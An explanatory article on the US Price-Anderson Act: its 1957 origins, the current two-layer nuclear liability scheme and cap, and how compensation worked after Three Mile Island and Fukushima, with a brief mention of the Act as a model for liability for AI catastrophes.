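# The Price-Anderson Act and Liability for AI Catastrophes

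## Why could nuclear reactors not be insured in 1957, and what did Congress do?

The Price-Anderson Act is a 1957 United States law that settles in advance who pays if a nuclear reactor injures people or damages property beyond the plant. It requires reactor operators to carry insurance, provides a second, larger source of money for damage beyond that insurance, and limits the total that everyone responsible must pay for one accident. The Act is named after its sponsors, Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson. Congress meant it to last ten years. It has renewed the Act ever since, now to the end of 2065, and the sum available for one accident has grown from about $560 million to more than $16 billion, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

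Insurers in the 1950s offered reactors more coverage than they had ever offered a single industrial plant, but they would not cover the worst possible accident.

### What an insurer needs

Liability insurance pays the damages that a policyholder owes to other people. To set a premium, the insurer estimates how often its customers will cause harm and how much each case will cost. If 100,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of causing an accident this year, and the average accident costs $10,000, the insurer expects 1,000 accidents and $10 million of claims. A premium of $100 per driver would cover those claims, before expenses and profit. If the accidents are independent, the standard deviation is about 31 accidents (the square root of 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), so the number of accidents will be within about 6% of the forecast in roughly 19 years out of 20.

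Car insurance works because drivers are many and much alike, one crash does not cause the next, no single crash can ruin the insurer, and decades of claims show what to expect. Reactors in the mid-1950s met none of these conditions. American companies had three central power stations planned or under construction in 1956, and insurers expected to judge each project separately. A single release of radioactivity could produce thousands of claims on the same day, from householders, neighbouring factories and the factories' injured workers. Nobody could put an upper limit on the losses. Insurers also had no record of claims to work from because, as McCullough, Mills and Teller observed, there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences.

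Suppose an insurer covered ten reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident costing $1 billion. The expected loss would be $1 million a year, or $100,000 per reactor, which a utility could easily pay. But the insurer would need a thousand years of such premiums to cover one accident, and the accident might happen in the second year. The insurer also couldn't know whether 1 in 10,000 was right. Ten years without an accident would be little help in telling, because the chance of that would be 99% at the assumed rate and still 90% if the true rate were ten times higher.

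### The search for cover, 1954–1956

The insurance problem did not arise while the government owned every reactor. During the Second World War, the army's atomic bomb project gave its contractors an indemnity, a promise to pay their legal liabilities. If a contractor's plant leaked and a court awarded the neighbours $1 million, the government would pay it. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study written for a group of energy contractors with an interest in keeping the Act, traces the later law back to those wartime contracts.

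The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government monopoly on reactors by allowing private companies to build and own them under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated the new industry. Licensees had to protect the government against any claim arising from the nuclear material it leased to them, whereas the government had previously protected its contractors.

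Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, the NRC's history of the period, credit Francis McCune of General Electric with the first warning. He told Congress at the 1954 hearings that liability for a reactor accident "is bigger than any that business has ever had to face", and that the damage could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurance company. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. If a utility worth $100 million causes $1 billion of harm, it pays $100 million and goes bankrupt, and most of the harm to its victims goes uncompensated. Because the utility knows this beforehand, it has less reason to guard against an accident that large than the damage would warrant.

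In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission gave ten insurance executives security clearances and opened its files to them. They reported in June that damage to the reactor itself resembled the boiler and machinery risks they already covered. They considered harm to outsiders the serious problem, because the possible catastrophe, however unlikely, was larger than anything known in industry. In October they thought they could find about $25 million of liability cover per plant. By May 1956 the companies had formed three pools, with each member contributing a share, and were offering $60 million to $65 million of combined liability and property cover per installation. No other American industry had ever had more than $15 million of cover.

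The utilities said that the insurance on offer was not enough. At a closed seminar in March 1956, the president of Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, said that his company would build its reactor but would not put fuel in it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said that they would not start building. Philip Sporn of American Gas and Electric said that insurers wanted experience that only operating reactors could supply, but no company would operate a reactor without insurance.

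There was some reason to doubt this. The same Consolidated Edison president had testified a year earlier that the lack of insurance would not hold up his plans. In January 1956 an expert panel appointed by Congress concluded that the problem could not delay anything for another two or three years, and called federal insurance a threat to private atomic enterprise. Representative Chet Holifield of California, who wanted the government to build reactors itself, mocked companies that had clamoured to enter the field and were now "putting their big toe in the water". The AEC's staff held that the case for federal help depended on whether the industry would go ahead without it. The evidence on that was mostly the word of companies that stood to receive free or cheap protection, and so had a reason to say they could not do without it. Still, McCune's point about assets did not depend on whether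 the companies were sincere, and it concerned the public as much as it did them.

### A ceiling of $500 million

By the spring of 1956, most of those involved wanted the government to cover damages beyond what private insurance would pay, but they disagreed about whether to limit that coverage. The AEC's staff argued that any ceiling would be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation. Senator Anderson, who had run an insurance agency in New Mexico before entering politics, doubted that Congress would pass what he called "a blank check".

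The $500 million figure had no actuarial basis. James Ramey, staff director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (the senators and representatives who oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, or AEC), suggested it as the halfway point between zero and a billion dollars. It looked generous after AEC Commissioner Willard Libby testified that a reactor of 100,000 thermal kilowatts would do an estimated $50 million to $200 million of property damage if it released all its radioactive products. Four weeks later, the AEC sent a letter with estimates for larger plants. These went up to $900 million for a plant of 200,000 electrical kilowatts, the size of the station that Commonwealth Edison was planning at Dresden, Illinois. Mazuzan and Walker found no sign that the letter changed anyone's mind.

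Because the government's promise had a ceiling, the companies would still owe any damages above it. So the bill included a liability cap, a legal limit on the total that responsible parties must pay for one accident. With a cap of $560 million, victims of an accident that did $1 billion of damage would have no legal claim on anyone for the last $440 million.

Holifield dissented, arguing that if hard-headed insurance companies would not cover reactors in full, Congress should not create conditions in which private firms could take "blind risks with human lives". Economists call this worry moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. A liability cap also weakens what some writers call a bond, which is something of value that a firm will lose if its product causes harm, and which gives others a reason to trust the product. For example, a buyer has more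 reason to trust a builder who deposits $50,000 with the town and forfeits it if the house collapses. A utility that could lose its whole fortune in a reactor accident gives its neighbours a similar reason for confidence, up to the size of that fortune.

The bill failed that July because Democrats had linked it to a plan for government-built reactors. The House sent that plan back to committee by 203 votes to 191, and the Democratic leaders then declined to bring the insurance bill to a vote.

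### WASH-740

The delay left time for a proper study of the worst case, which Anderson had requested from the AEC. In March 1957 the AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its report number, WASH-740. It calculated the effects of the worst accidents that could happen at a typical power reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the upper estimates as 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter critical of nuclear power, adds that the calculation placed the reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city.

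The AEC judged such an accident extremely unlikely but could not rigorously say how unlikely, and the Environment & Society Portal faults the study for lacking a proper calculation of probability. An insurer needs to know both the size of a possible loss and its probability. After WASH-740, insurers had an alarming estimate of the size but still knew almost nothing about the probability. The $7 billion estimate, which excluded deaths and injuries, was more than twelve times the $560 million that the bill would make available under its proposed ceiling.

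The Joint Committee returned to the bill that same month, in hearings it published as *Governmental Indemnity and Reactor Safety* (1957), and the $500 million stayed in the bill.

### The bargain of September 1957

The Act became law on 2 September. The stated purpose of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957) is "to protect the public and to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry", and each of its main provisions mostly serves one of those two aims.

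For the public there was compulsory cover. An operator of a power reactor of 100,000 electrical kilowatts or more had to carry as much liability insurance as private companies would sell, about $60 million at the time. Above that the government gave an indemnity of up to $500 million per accident, legal costs included. For the industry there was the cap, set at the sum of the two. Had the damage in an accident come to one of the following amounts, the bill would have fallen like this:

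| Damage to the public | Private insurance | Federal indemnity | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | nothing | nothing |
| $300 million | $60 million | $240 million | nothing |
| $7 billion | $60 million | $500 million | $6.44 billion |

If damages seemed likely to exceed the cap, a federal court could ration the money among claimants and reserve some for injuries, such as cancers, that might appear years later. The committee expected Congress to consider voting more money after such a disaster, but the statute required only that Congress receive a report on the causes and the damage.

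The indemnity also protected suppliers, because it covered the operator and "any other person who may be liable". This arrangement became known as channelling, which means directing all liability, or its cost, to one party so that suppliers do not bear it. If a faulty valve caused a release, the victims could still sue the valve-maker, but the operator's insurance and the federal indemnity would pay. This protected small firms that could never have bought $60 million of cover to sell one component. It also protected General Electric, which was large enough that victims might otherwise have collected substantial damages from it.

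Congress did not make it easier to win a case in 1957. It left the rules of liability to each state, and some states might require proof of carelessness. Strict liability means liability for harm without such proof, as when a company that stores dynamite must pay for an explosion even though it took every precaution. In 1966, Congress came close to imposing strict liability for the gravest nuclear accidents by making those the Act protects give up their main legal defences.

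Operators paid the government a small fee for the indemnity. AEC staff had proposed a nominal $100 to cover paperwork, because nobody could price the risk, but the Bureau of the Budget objected that protection without a charge is a subsidy. The Act set the fee for commercial reactors at $30 a year per 1,000 thermal kilowatts, so a reactor of the size that WASH-740 assumed would pay $15,000 a year for $500 million of protection. The government would break even only if an accident large enough to use up the whole sum happened no more than about once in 33,000 years of operation, and in 1957 no one had the evidence to say whether accidents would be that rare.

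Congress also attached safety conditions. It made the AEC's committee of outside reactor experts permanent by law, required the committee to review every power reactor application and publish its findings, and made public hearings compulsory. The insurers had asked in 1955 for the committee to continue, saying they could not cover reactors without it. Congress offered indemnity only for reactors licensed before August 1967. The insurers had suggested that by then experience would let them cover more of the risk themselves.

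Since 2024, several writers on AI policy have revisited the Price-Anderson Act. They argue that the companies training the most capable AI models could cause an accident that costs more than they own and more than any insurer will cover, and that insurers again have no record of losses from which to set a premium. The Act is the best-known case of Congress addressing that problem before an accident.

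## Who pays for a reactor accident in the United States today?

If a large commercial reactor had an accident today, the insurers of the damaged site would pay first, and then the owners of every large reactor in the country would share the cost. Beyond about $16.3 billion, nobody has a legal duty to pay. A large reactor is one that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, which includes every commercial power reactor now running in the United States. In 1957 the federal government promised up to $500 million per reactor accident, but it no longer promises any money for accidents at large commercial reactors.

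### Two layers of private money

The primary layer is the liability insurance that each reactor site must buy. The Act's current text, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, sets the amount at the most that private insurers will sell "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms", so the requirement changes with the market. The law firm note *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (Morgan Lewis, 2023) reports the latest increase, from $450 million to $500 million at the start of 2024. This amount covers the whole site, however many reactors it has.

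Only one pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells this cover. According to the NRC, the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Ignoring expenses, the insurers would break even at that premium if each such site claimed its full $500 million about once every 450 years and made no smaller claims.

The secondary layer is an industry fund that pays once the primary layer is spent. Operators contribute to it through retrospective premiums, which they owe only after an accident, at whichever reactor it happens. The most an operator can owe for one accident is $158.026 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5% (about $7.9 million) if claims and legal costs exceed everything else available. Ninety-five reactors take part: the 94 in operation and San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which still belongs to the scheme although it no longer runs.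 The full sum for one accident is therefore:

- primary layer: $500 million
- retrospective premiums: 95 × $158.026 million = $15.01 billion
- surcharge: 95 × $7.9 million = $0.75 billion
- total: $16.26 billion, usually rounded to $16.3 billion

The NRC describes the secondary layer as containing about $15 billion, but reactor operators would have to raise that money after an accident.

The NRC must adjust the maximum premium for inflation at least once every five years. Its latest adjustment (NRC 2023) raised it from $131.056 million to $158.026 million. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed that figure in August 2026. The next adjustment is due in 2028.

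The total also depends on how many reactors take part. The country had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020. With 110 in the scheme at today's rates, the total would be about $2.5 billion higher. Each time an operator retires a reactor and withdraws it from the scheme, the compensation available for an accident at any of the others falls by about $166 million.

An operator also cannot owe more than $24.714 million per reactor in one calendar year for one accident, so the whole industry would pay at most about $2.35 billion a year. Collecting the full amount would take seven annual payments.

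### Three accidents

Here is how the bill would fall for accidents of three sizes, with legal costs left out:

| Damage to the public | Site's insurance | All operators together | Each reactor's share | No funded payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $3 billion | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $26.3 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $83.7 billion |

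In the $400 million accident, the insurers pay the full amount and other operators owe nothing. No American accident has gone beyond the primary layer. Three Mile Island in 1979, the most expensive so far, cost the insurers about $71 million.

In the $3 billion accident, each operator would owe $26.3 million per reactor. The yearly limit is $24.7 million per reactor, so the operator would pay that amount in the first year and the remaining $1.6 million in the second. The operator of the damaged reactor would owe the same premium per reactor as every other operator, which is less than 1% of the damage to the public. A company that owned 20 reactors would owe about $526 million, even if none of them was involved.

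If the yearly limit delayed payments to victims, the NRC would have to ask Congress for an advance, or borrow from the Treasury where Congress had approved the borrowing. In the $3 billion accident, the advance would be about $150 million. Operators would repay it, with interest, from their later premiums.

The government takes a larger risk if an operator cannot pay at all. In the $100 billion accident, the company with 20 reactors would owe about $3.3 billion over seven years. The NRC can let a struggling operator pay less in a given year and make up the difference later, with interest. It can also guarantee the premiums of an operator that defaults, and in return take a claim on the plant and its revenues, or agree in advance that the operator will lose its licence if it defaults. Taxpayers would lose whatever the NRC failed to recover. So some public money backs the secondary layer, but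 as credit to the operators and not as an extra sum for victims.

These limits apply to each nuclear incident, and one disaster might involve several. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, considers simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site. It counts a full set of premiums for each damaged reactor, which gives a cap of $47.8 billion. Operators across the country would then owe nearly $500 million for each of their reactors. The NRC may lower the yearly payments when more than one incident happens in a year, so victims could wait longer for the money.

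Both layers pay only for harm to outsiders, including injuries, damaged property and the living expenses of people who have to leave their homes. For the plant itself, the NRC requires the operator to carry separate insurance of at least $1.06 billion per site, to pay for stabilising and decontaminating the reactor after an accident. The NRC added this rule after Three Mile Island because it feared that an operator might not be able to afford the clean-up.

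### What lies above the cap

The Act has no third, government-paid layer for large reactors, although two 2026 papers on AI describe one. The U.S. Code limits the combined liability of everyone responsible to the primary layer, the retrospective premiums and the surcharge. Once that money runs out, victims have no legal claim on the operator or the company that built the reactor, and no promise of payment from the Treasury.

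Any payment above the liability limit would need the approval of Congress, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. The Congressional Research Service explains this, but earlier in the same report it writes that the NRC indemnifies operators against awards above the limit. That is wrong, because the NRC's duty to indemnify covers only licences for which it requires less than $560 million of financial protection, and a large reactor must have more than $15 billion. The operator's liability also stops at the limit, so there would be nothing to indemnify.

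For damage above the cap, Congress has committed itself to a procedure. The NRC must survey the causes and the damage and publish a report. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of money, and at least one plan for compensating everyone in full. The Senate then has 60 days of session to pass a resolution approving a plan. If a committee has not acted after 20 days, supporters can move to bring the resolution to the floor, where debate can last at most ten hours. The Senate can change these rules.

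The NRC summarises this by saying that Congress is "committed to determine whether additional disaster relief is required". The statute makes a stronger commitment, that Congress "will" review the accident and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to provide full and prompt compensation. But a future Congress would decide what was necessary, and it could choose partial compensation or none. After a disaster of that size the political pressure to pay would presumably be enormous, but victims couldn't go to court to enforce the commitment.

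The industry might still pay some of the excess. The cap limits reactor operators' liability in court, but the Act expressly allows Congress to raise the money by taxing them. If Congress tried to recover the whole $83.7 billion in the third example this way, the tax would be about $880 million per reactor.

### How the federal promise disappeared

Congress phased out the government's contribution. A 1965 amendment reduced the government's $500 million share by one dollar for every dollar of private protection required above the original $60 million. If insurers offered $100 million, for example, the government would cover $460 million, and victims would still have $560 million available.

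In 1975 Congress created the retrospective premium and set it at between $2 million and $5 million per reactor. These premiums counted as private protection, so every new reactor that joined the scheme reduced the government's share. With the $140 million of primary insurance available in 1979, reaching $560 million without federal money would have taken 84 reactors owing $5 million each. *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress* (Doane, 2021), a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners, dates the effective end of federal indemnity for large operating reactors to 1982.

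The 1975 law also let the cap rise once private protection passed $560 million, and it committed Congress to review any accident whose damage exceeded the cap. From 1982, each extra reactor in the scheme added money for victims, though only $5 million, where previously it had just saved the government money. By 1988 the cap was about $715 million, according to Brown, the study written for energy contractors.

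Congress made a much larger change that year, raising the maximum premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, payable at no more than $10 million a year, and linking the maximum to inflation. The cap rose roughly tenfold, to about $7.3 billion. Congress also created the procedure for presidential compensation plans and ordered a commission to study how to compensate victims fully when damages exceed the cap. In 2005 it raised the maximum premium to $95.8 million and the yearly limit to $15 million, and linked the yearly limit to inflation as well. Today's figures are the 2005 amounts after four inflation adjustments.

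Taxpayers and victims both gained from this. The government's exposure for a large reactor fell from $500 million to the risk that operators default, while the money available to victims grew to 29 times the original $560 million, without adjusting for inflation. The operators paid for this by insuring one another, which was impossible in 1957 because there was nobody to pool with, and became possible only once there were dozens of operators.

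### Where the government still pays

Federal indemnity survives for three groups: small reactors, universities and the contractors of the Department of Energy.

Operators of reactors below 100 megawatts buy a smaller primary policy and do not participate in the secondary layer. The NRC sets the policy at between $4.5 million and $74 million, using a formula based on the reactor's capacity and the nearby population. The government then covers damage up to a total of $560 million, the same cap as in 1957.

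This rule was meant for small plants, but it could soon apply to fairly big ones. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Together they would generate 462 megawatts, but because each is below the threshold, the Congressional Research Service concludes that one policy of up to $74 million would cover all six. The government would owe up to $486 million more. In a $3 billion accident, the victims would have no legal claim to the remaining $2.44 billion, whereas victims of an equally costly accident at a large reactor would be paid in full. The plant's owner would also contribute nothing after an accident elsewhere.

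A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors, by contrast, would count as a single large reactor. Since 2005, the NRC has had to treat reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each this way if they share a site and total no more than 1,300 megawatts. The owner would pay one retrospective premium instead of six, and the full $16.3 billion would be available to compensate people living nearby. Doane acknowledged that the treatment of the smallest reactors might be inequitable. The staff thought the NRC could correct this through its own regulations, and did not ask Congress to change the Act.

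Nonprofit universities that run reactors for teaching need no insurance under the Act. The government indemnifies them for up to $500 million per accident, above the first $250,000.

By far the largest federal promise goes to companies that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, including weapons plants and laboratories. The department indemnifies them for up to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States, which is also the cap on their liability. The department may require these companies to carry insurance, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it can cover their entire liability itself, so taxpayers would ultimately pay. In a report to Congress, the Department of Energy (2023) called the arrangement cost-effective and said there was no adequate alternative.

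Brown records two attempts to make careless contractors bear more of the cost. In 1988 Congress rejected a proposal to let the government recover its money from contractors at fault, and instead added civil and criminal penalties for safety violations. The House tried again before the 2005 amendments and failed. The indemnity therefore applies even when a contractor's managers have been grossly negligent. Contractors told Congress that they would not work for the department without it. Utilities made a similar claim in 1956, and both groups stood to benefit from the protection.

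### Rules for claimants and courts

The cap came with several changes to the law of damages, some of which help victims.

Under a 1966 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act, the NRC may require operators and their insurers to waive three kinds of defence in advance. The waivers apply after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", roughly an accident with a severe release of radioactivity. Operators and insurers then cannot argue that nobody was at fault or that the victim was careless. They also cannot claim the immunity that some states give to charities and public bodies, or object that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. A farmer whose land is contaminated would still have to prove that the release caused the damage and what the damage cost, but not that anyone at the plant had made a mistake. After a smaller accident, the operator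 keeps its defences, and the farmer has to prove carelessness if his state's law requires it.

The deadline for claims matters because cancers can take decades to appear. The 1966 law let operators reject any claim brought more than ten years after the accident. Congress extended the limit to 20 years in 1975 and removed it in 1988. Someone exposed in 2030 who learned in 2055 that the exposure had caused a cancer would be too late to sue under the 1975 rule. Under current law, that person could sue until 2058, three years after learning the cause.

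Channelling still protects suppliers much as it did in 1957, and their liability counts towards the same cap as the operator's. Every ordinary property and liability policy in the United States excludes nuclear accidents, so a family whose house becomes uninhabitable cannot claim on its home insurance and depends on the Act for compensation.

All lawsuits over a reactor accident can go to one federal court, in the district where the accident happened. In 1966 Congress applied this rule only to extraordinary nuclear occurrences. In 1988 it extended the rule to every nuclear incident and to cases already under way in state courts. For a large accident, senior judges can appoint a panel to group similar claims and decide which to hear first.

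If claims may exceed the cap, that court also decides how to divide the money. Payments can reach 15% of the cap, or about $2.4 billion for a large reactor, before the court must approve each one. It normally does so under a plan that divides the money among injuries, property damage and illnesses that have not yet appeared. In the $100 billion accident, dividing the money in proportion to damage would give each claimant about 16 cents per dollar. A court could instead pay the injured in full and leave less for property owners. The same money also covers lawyers' costs that the court finds reasonable.

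It is still unclear whether courts can award punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, over an accident at a large reactor. Since 1988 no court may award them against anyone for whom the United States "is obligated to make payments" under an indemnity agreement. Read literally, this does not protect operators of large reactors, because the government no longer pays anything for them. On another reading, it protects everyone who has signed an indemnity agreement, whether or not federal money is due. Doane reported that federal district courts had reached conflicting conclusions, and the NRC's staff asked Congress to clarify the rule, as the NRC had in its previous report.

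Punitive damages could affect victims as well as operators. Suppose a jury decided that managers had knowingly run a reactor with a broken safety system, and added $1 billion in punitive damages to the plaintiffs' compensation. That award would presumably count towards the cap like any other liability for the accident. If money was already running short, the award would leave less for other victims.

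### The extension to 2065

The Act has always had an expiry date, but expiry affects only new reactors and new Energy Department contracts. An operator that already holds a licence keeps its coverage for as long as the reactor runs. The NRC's authority to cover new plants lapsed from August 2002 to February 2003, and again from the end of 2003 to August 2005, while existing plants kept their coverage.

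Before the most recent deadline, at the end of 2025, Congress asked the NRC whether to continue or change the Act. The NRC's reply, *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), covers the state of the industry, the supply of private insurance and the burden that larger retrospective premiums would place on operators. In a covering letter, NRC chairman Hanson (2021) told Congress that the report recommended "only modest changes".

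However, the NRC did suggest an extension of ten years rather than the typical twenty, mainly because companies were beginning to build new kinds of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). The NRC's staff had argued that a shorter term would let Congress reconsider the Act once it knew more about these designs and how many old plants were closing.

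In March 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065, and raised the indemnity for Energy Department contractors' accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion. It did not change the rest of the scheme, including the wording on punitive damages and the $560 million cap for small reactors. The next report on whether the Act needs changing is due by the end of 2061.

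## Who paid when reactors failed, with and without a cap?

No American operator has paid a retrospective premium. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came closest, using up about half of the primary layer. The 2011 Fukushima accident was far larger. Japanese law set no limit on the operator's liability, but the operator could not pay, and the government has advanced nearly all the compensation.

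### Three Mile Island

The insurers had $140 million of primary cover for the site. According to the NRC, they were ready to pay by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Their adjusters gave families cash for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they did not spend. Families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families.

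Larger claims took years to settle. *Three Mile Island Litigation*, a case summary by Berger Montague, the law firm that led the class action, records a $25 million settlement in 1981 for people and businesses with property damage or economic losses. In February 1985 a county judge approved a further $3.3 million for 19 people who claimed injuries, including $1,095,000 for a five-year-old boy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million* adds that the insurers had already settled about 250 other claims. These claims were settled out of court, so no court had to decide whether radiation had hurt anyone.

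By the time the litigation ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million, including legal costs. The 1981 and 1985 settlements account for $28.3 million of that. The remaining $43 million or so went to evacuees, lost wages, smaller settlements and the cost of fighting the claims the insurers did not settle.

Other operators would have had to contribute to claims above $140 million. The NRC put the private protection then available at $475 million, which implies that 67 reactors would have contributed $5 million each on top of the first $140 million. Federal indemnity would have covered the last $85 million below the cap.

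### Why the cancer claims failed

More than 2,000 residents sued over tumours they blamed on the accident. They lost because they could not prove how much radiation had reached them.

A tumour caused by radiation usually looks like any other. Suppose 40 people in a town of 100 would develop cancer anyway, and a radiation release causes one more case. None of the 41 people with cancer can show that theirs is the extra case. A court asks whether radiation was more likely than not the cause, so a plaintiff generally needs evidence of a dose high enough to make radiation a more likely cause than all the others combined.

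The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *In re TMI Litigation* (1999) sets out the history of the case. In 1995 the same court had ruled that each plaintiff must prove four things:

- the defendants released more radiation than federal rules allowed in 1979;
- the plaintiff was exposed to that radiation, though not necessarily at a prohibited level;
- the plaintiff has an injury;
- the radiation caused it.

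The Act's waivers of legal defences apply only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC decided in 1980 that Three Mile Island was not one, so the waivers did not help the plaintiffs. Even with the waivers, they would have had to prove that radiation caused their tumours.

The parties picked ten plaintiffs for a first trial, and the ten hired experts to estimate their radiation doses. According to Quimbee's *In re Three Mile Island Litigation*, a summary for law students, the meteorologist Ignaz Vergeiner argued that the weather and terrain had stopped the radioactive plume from dispersing, so that it settled over the neighbourhood. Other experts relied on a study of trees, chromosome tests and local cancer rates. The trial judge, Sylvia Rambo, considered most of the experts well qualified but many of their methods unreliable, and she excluded nearly all of the dose evidence. In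 1996 she ruled against all of the plaintiffs, not just the ten.

The Third Circuit upheld the ruling against the ten in 1999 but revived the other plaintiffs' claims because it could not tell whether they had agreed to rely on the same theory. It later held that these plaintiffs could not add new evidence. In December 2002 the court's decision in *In re TMI Cases Consolidated II* ended the case because their evidence had the same gaps. One of their lawyers told The Vindicator that nothing more could be done (*For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say*).

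The Act itself caused part of the delay. Many plaintiffs first sued in the early 1980s, and the defendants moved the state cases into federal court. The Third Circuit then held that the Act gave federal courts no authority over these cases, so they went back to Pennsylvania's courts. The 1988 amendments returned them to federal court. The amendments also ended the claims of 42 people who had sued in Mississippi because that state allowed more time to file. The amended Act applied Pennsylvania's two-year deadline, which they had missed.

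The rulings on dose probably decided whether the secondary layer would be needed. The 19 plaintiffs who settled in 1985 received an average of about $174,000 each. If 2,000 others had won that much each, their awards would have totaled about $347 million, but only about $69 million of the primary cover was left. Other operators would have owed the remaining $278 million, or about $4 million per reactor. Punitive damages could have added more. *TMI Plaintiffs Can Seek Damages* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1995) reported that the Third Circuit had allowed the plaintiffs to seek them and to collect from both layers.

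Three Mile Island is good evidence that the primary layer can get money to evacuees quickly, but it is no evidence that dozens of competing utilities would pay promptly for another utility's accident.

### The damaged reactor

Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost far more than the harm to outsiders. The work took 14 years and cost about $1 billion, according to *Guilty plea in Three Mile Island Disaster*, a short history of the criminal case against the plant's operator. The liability cover paid none of this, and the owner had only $300 million of property insurance.

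The owner, General Public Utilities, could not afford the rest of the clean-up cost alone. In 1981 Pennsylvania's governor, Dick Thornburgh, proposed sharing it among the company and its customers, its insurers, the rest of the nuclear industry, the federal government, and the states of Pennsylvania and New Jersey. All of them contributed, so taxpayers helped pay for the accident even though its liability claims were far below the cap.

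The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, paid very little. The Act protects suppliers from the cost of the public's claims, but it did not stop the reactor's owner, General Public Utilities, from suing for its own losses. The owner demanded $4 billion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) reported that the owner settled for rebates of up to $37 million on equipment and services over ten years, which it promised to spend on the clean-up. That was less than 1% of the demand and about 4% of the clean-up bill.

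### Fukushima

Japan's 1961 compensation law makes a reactor's operator strictly liable without limit, and victims cannot sue anyone else. But the law required the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to hold only ¥120 billion (about $750 million at spring 2026 exchange rates) in financial security for the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Private insurers would not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so TEPCO had bought that coverage from the government.

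The law also excuses the operator after an exceptionally severe natural disaster. Although the March 2011 tsunami killed thousands of people, the government took the view that it did not qualify, and TEPCO accepted liability.

TEPCO's cover paid ¥188.9 billion for its two damaged sites in Fukushima. By January 2026 the company expected to owe ¥13.67 trillion in compensation, according to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. The cover paid about 1.4% of that amount. Japan IR's *Application for Change in Amount of Financial Assistance (23rd Time)* (2026), another summary from the same website, reports that TEPCO had requested ¥13.48 trillion in state-financed help, which is the expected compensation minus the ¥188.9 billion.

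### How the state kept TEPCO solvent

In 2011 Japan created a state-backed body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF), to get money to victims without letting TEPCO collapse. The government gives the NDF special bonds, which the NDF can exchange for cash. TEPCO estimates what it will have to pay claimants in the coming weeks and applies for that amount, which the NDF gives it as a grant to pay them. Because TEPCO can count the grants as income, its compensation debts do not wipe out its assets.

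TEPCO has been receiving financial assistance for 15 years. In September 2019 it received ¥126.9 billion for its 92nd request, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2019). Its 172nd request brought ¥4.8 billion, on top of ¥11,552.4 billion in earlier grants, according to a 2026 TEPCO document with the same title. TEPCO's list of notices (2026) includes another announcement of assistance on 28 September.

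The expected bill has also kept growing. In March 2025 the government provided another ¥1.9 trillion in bonds, partly because other countries had restricted imports from Japan after TEPCO began releasing treated water into the sea. A year later, TEPCO applied for more money because its compensation costs had risen again, according to Japan IR's *Application for Certification of Change to the Special Business Plan* (2026).

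The NDF is supposed to return the money to the Treasury over several decades. All of Japan's nuclear operators pay the NDF a yearly contribution, and TEPCO pays an extra one. NDF and TEPCO's *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), the company's fifth recovery plan, assumes that TEPCO will pay about ¥68 billion a year as its ordinary contribution and ¥100 billion as its extra one. At that rate, TEPCO alone would need about 69 years to repay the grants it has received so far. The other operators' contributions shorten this time, and those operators can recover the cost from their customers. The grants carry no interest, so taxpayers also bear the cost of waiting for repayment.

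The government planned to recover another ¥4 trillion, the cost of decontaminating land around the plant, by selling the NDF's shares in TEPCO at a profit. For that to work, TEPCO's shares would have to be worth about ¥7.5 trillion in total. In April 2026 they were worth about ¥1.0 trillion, according to Japan IR. The NDF and TEPCO acknowledge that they cannot currently see how to reach the target. TEPCO has spent more cash than it has earned every year since 2018, and neither organization expects restarting two reactors at the company's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant to solve the problem.

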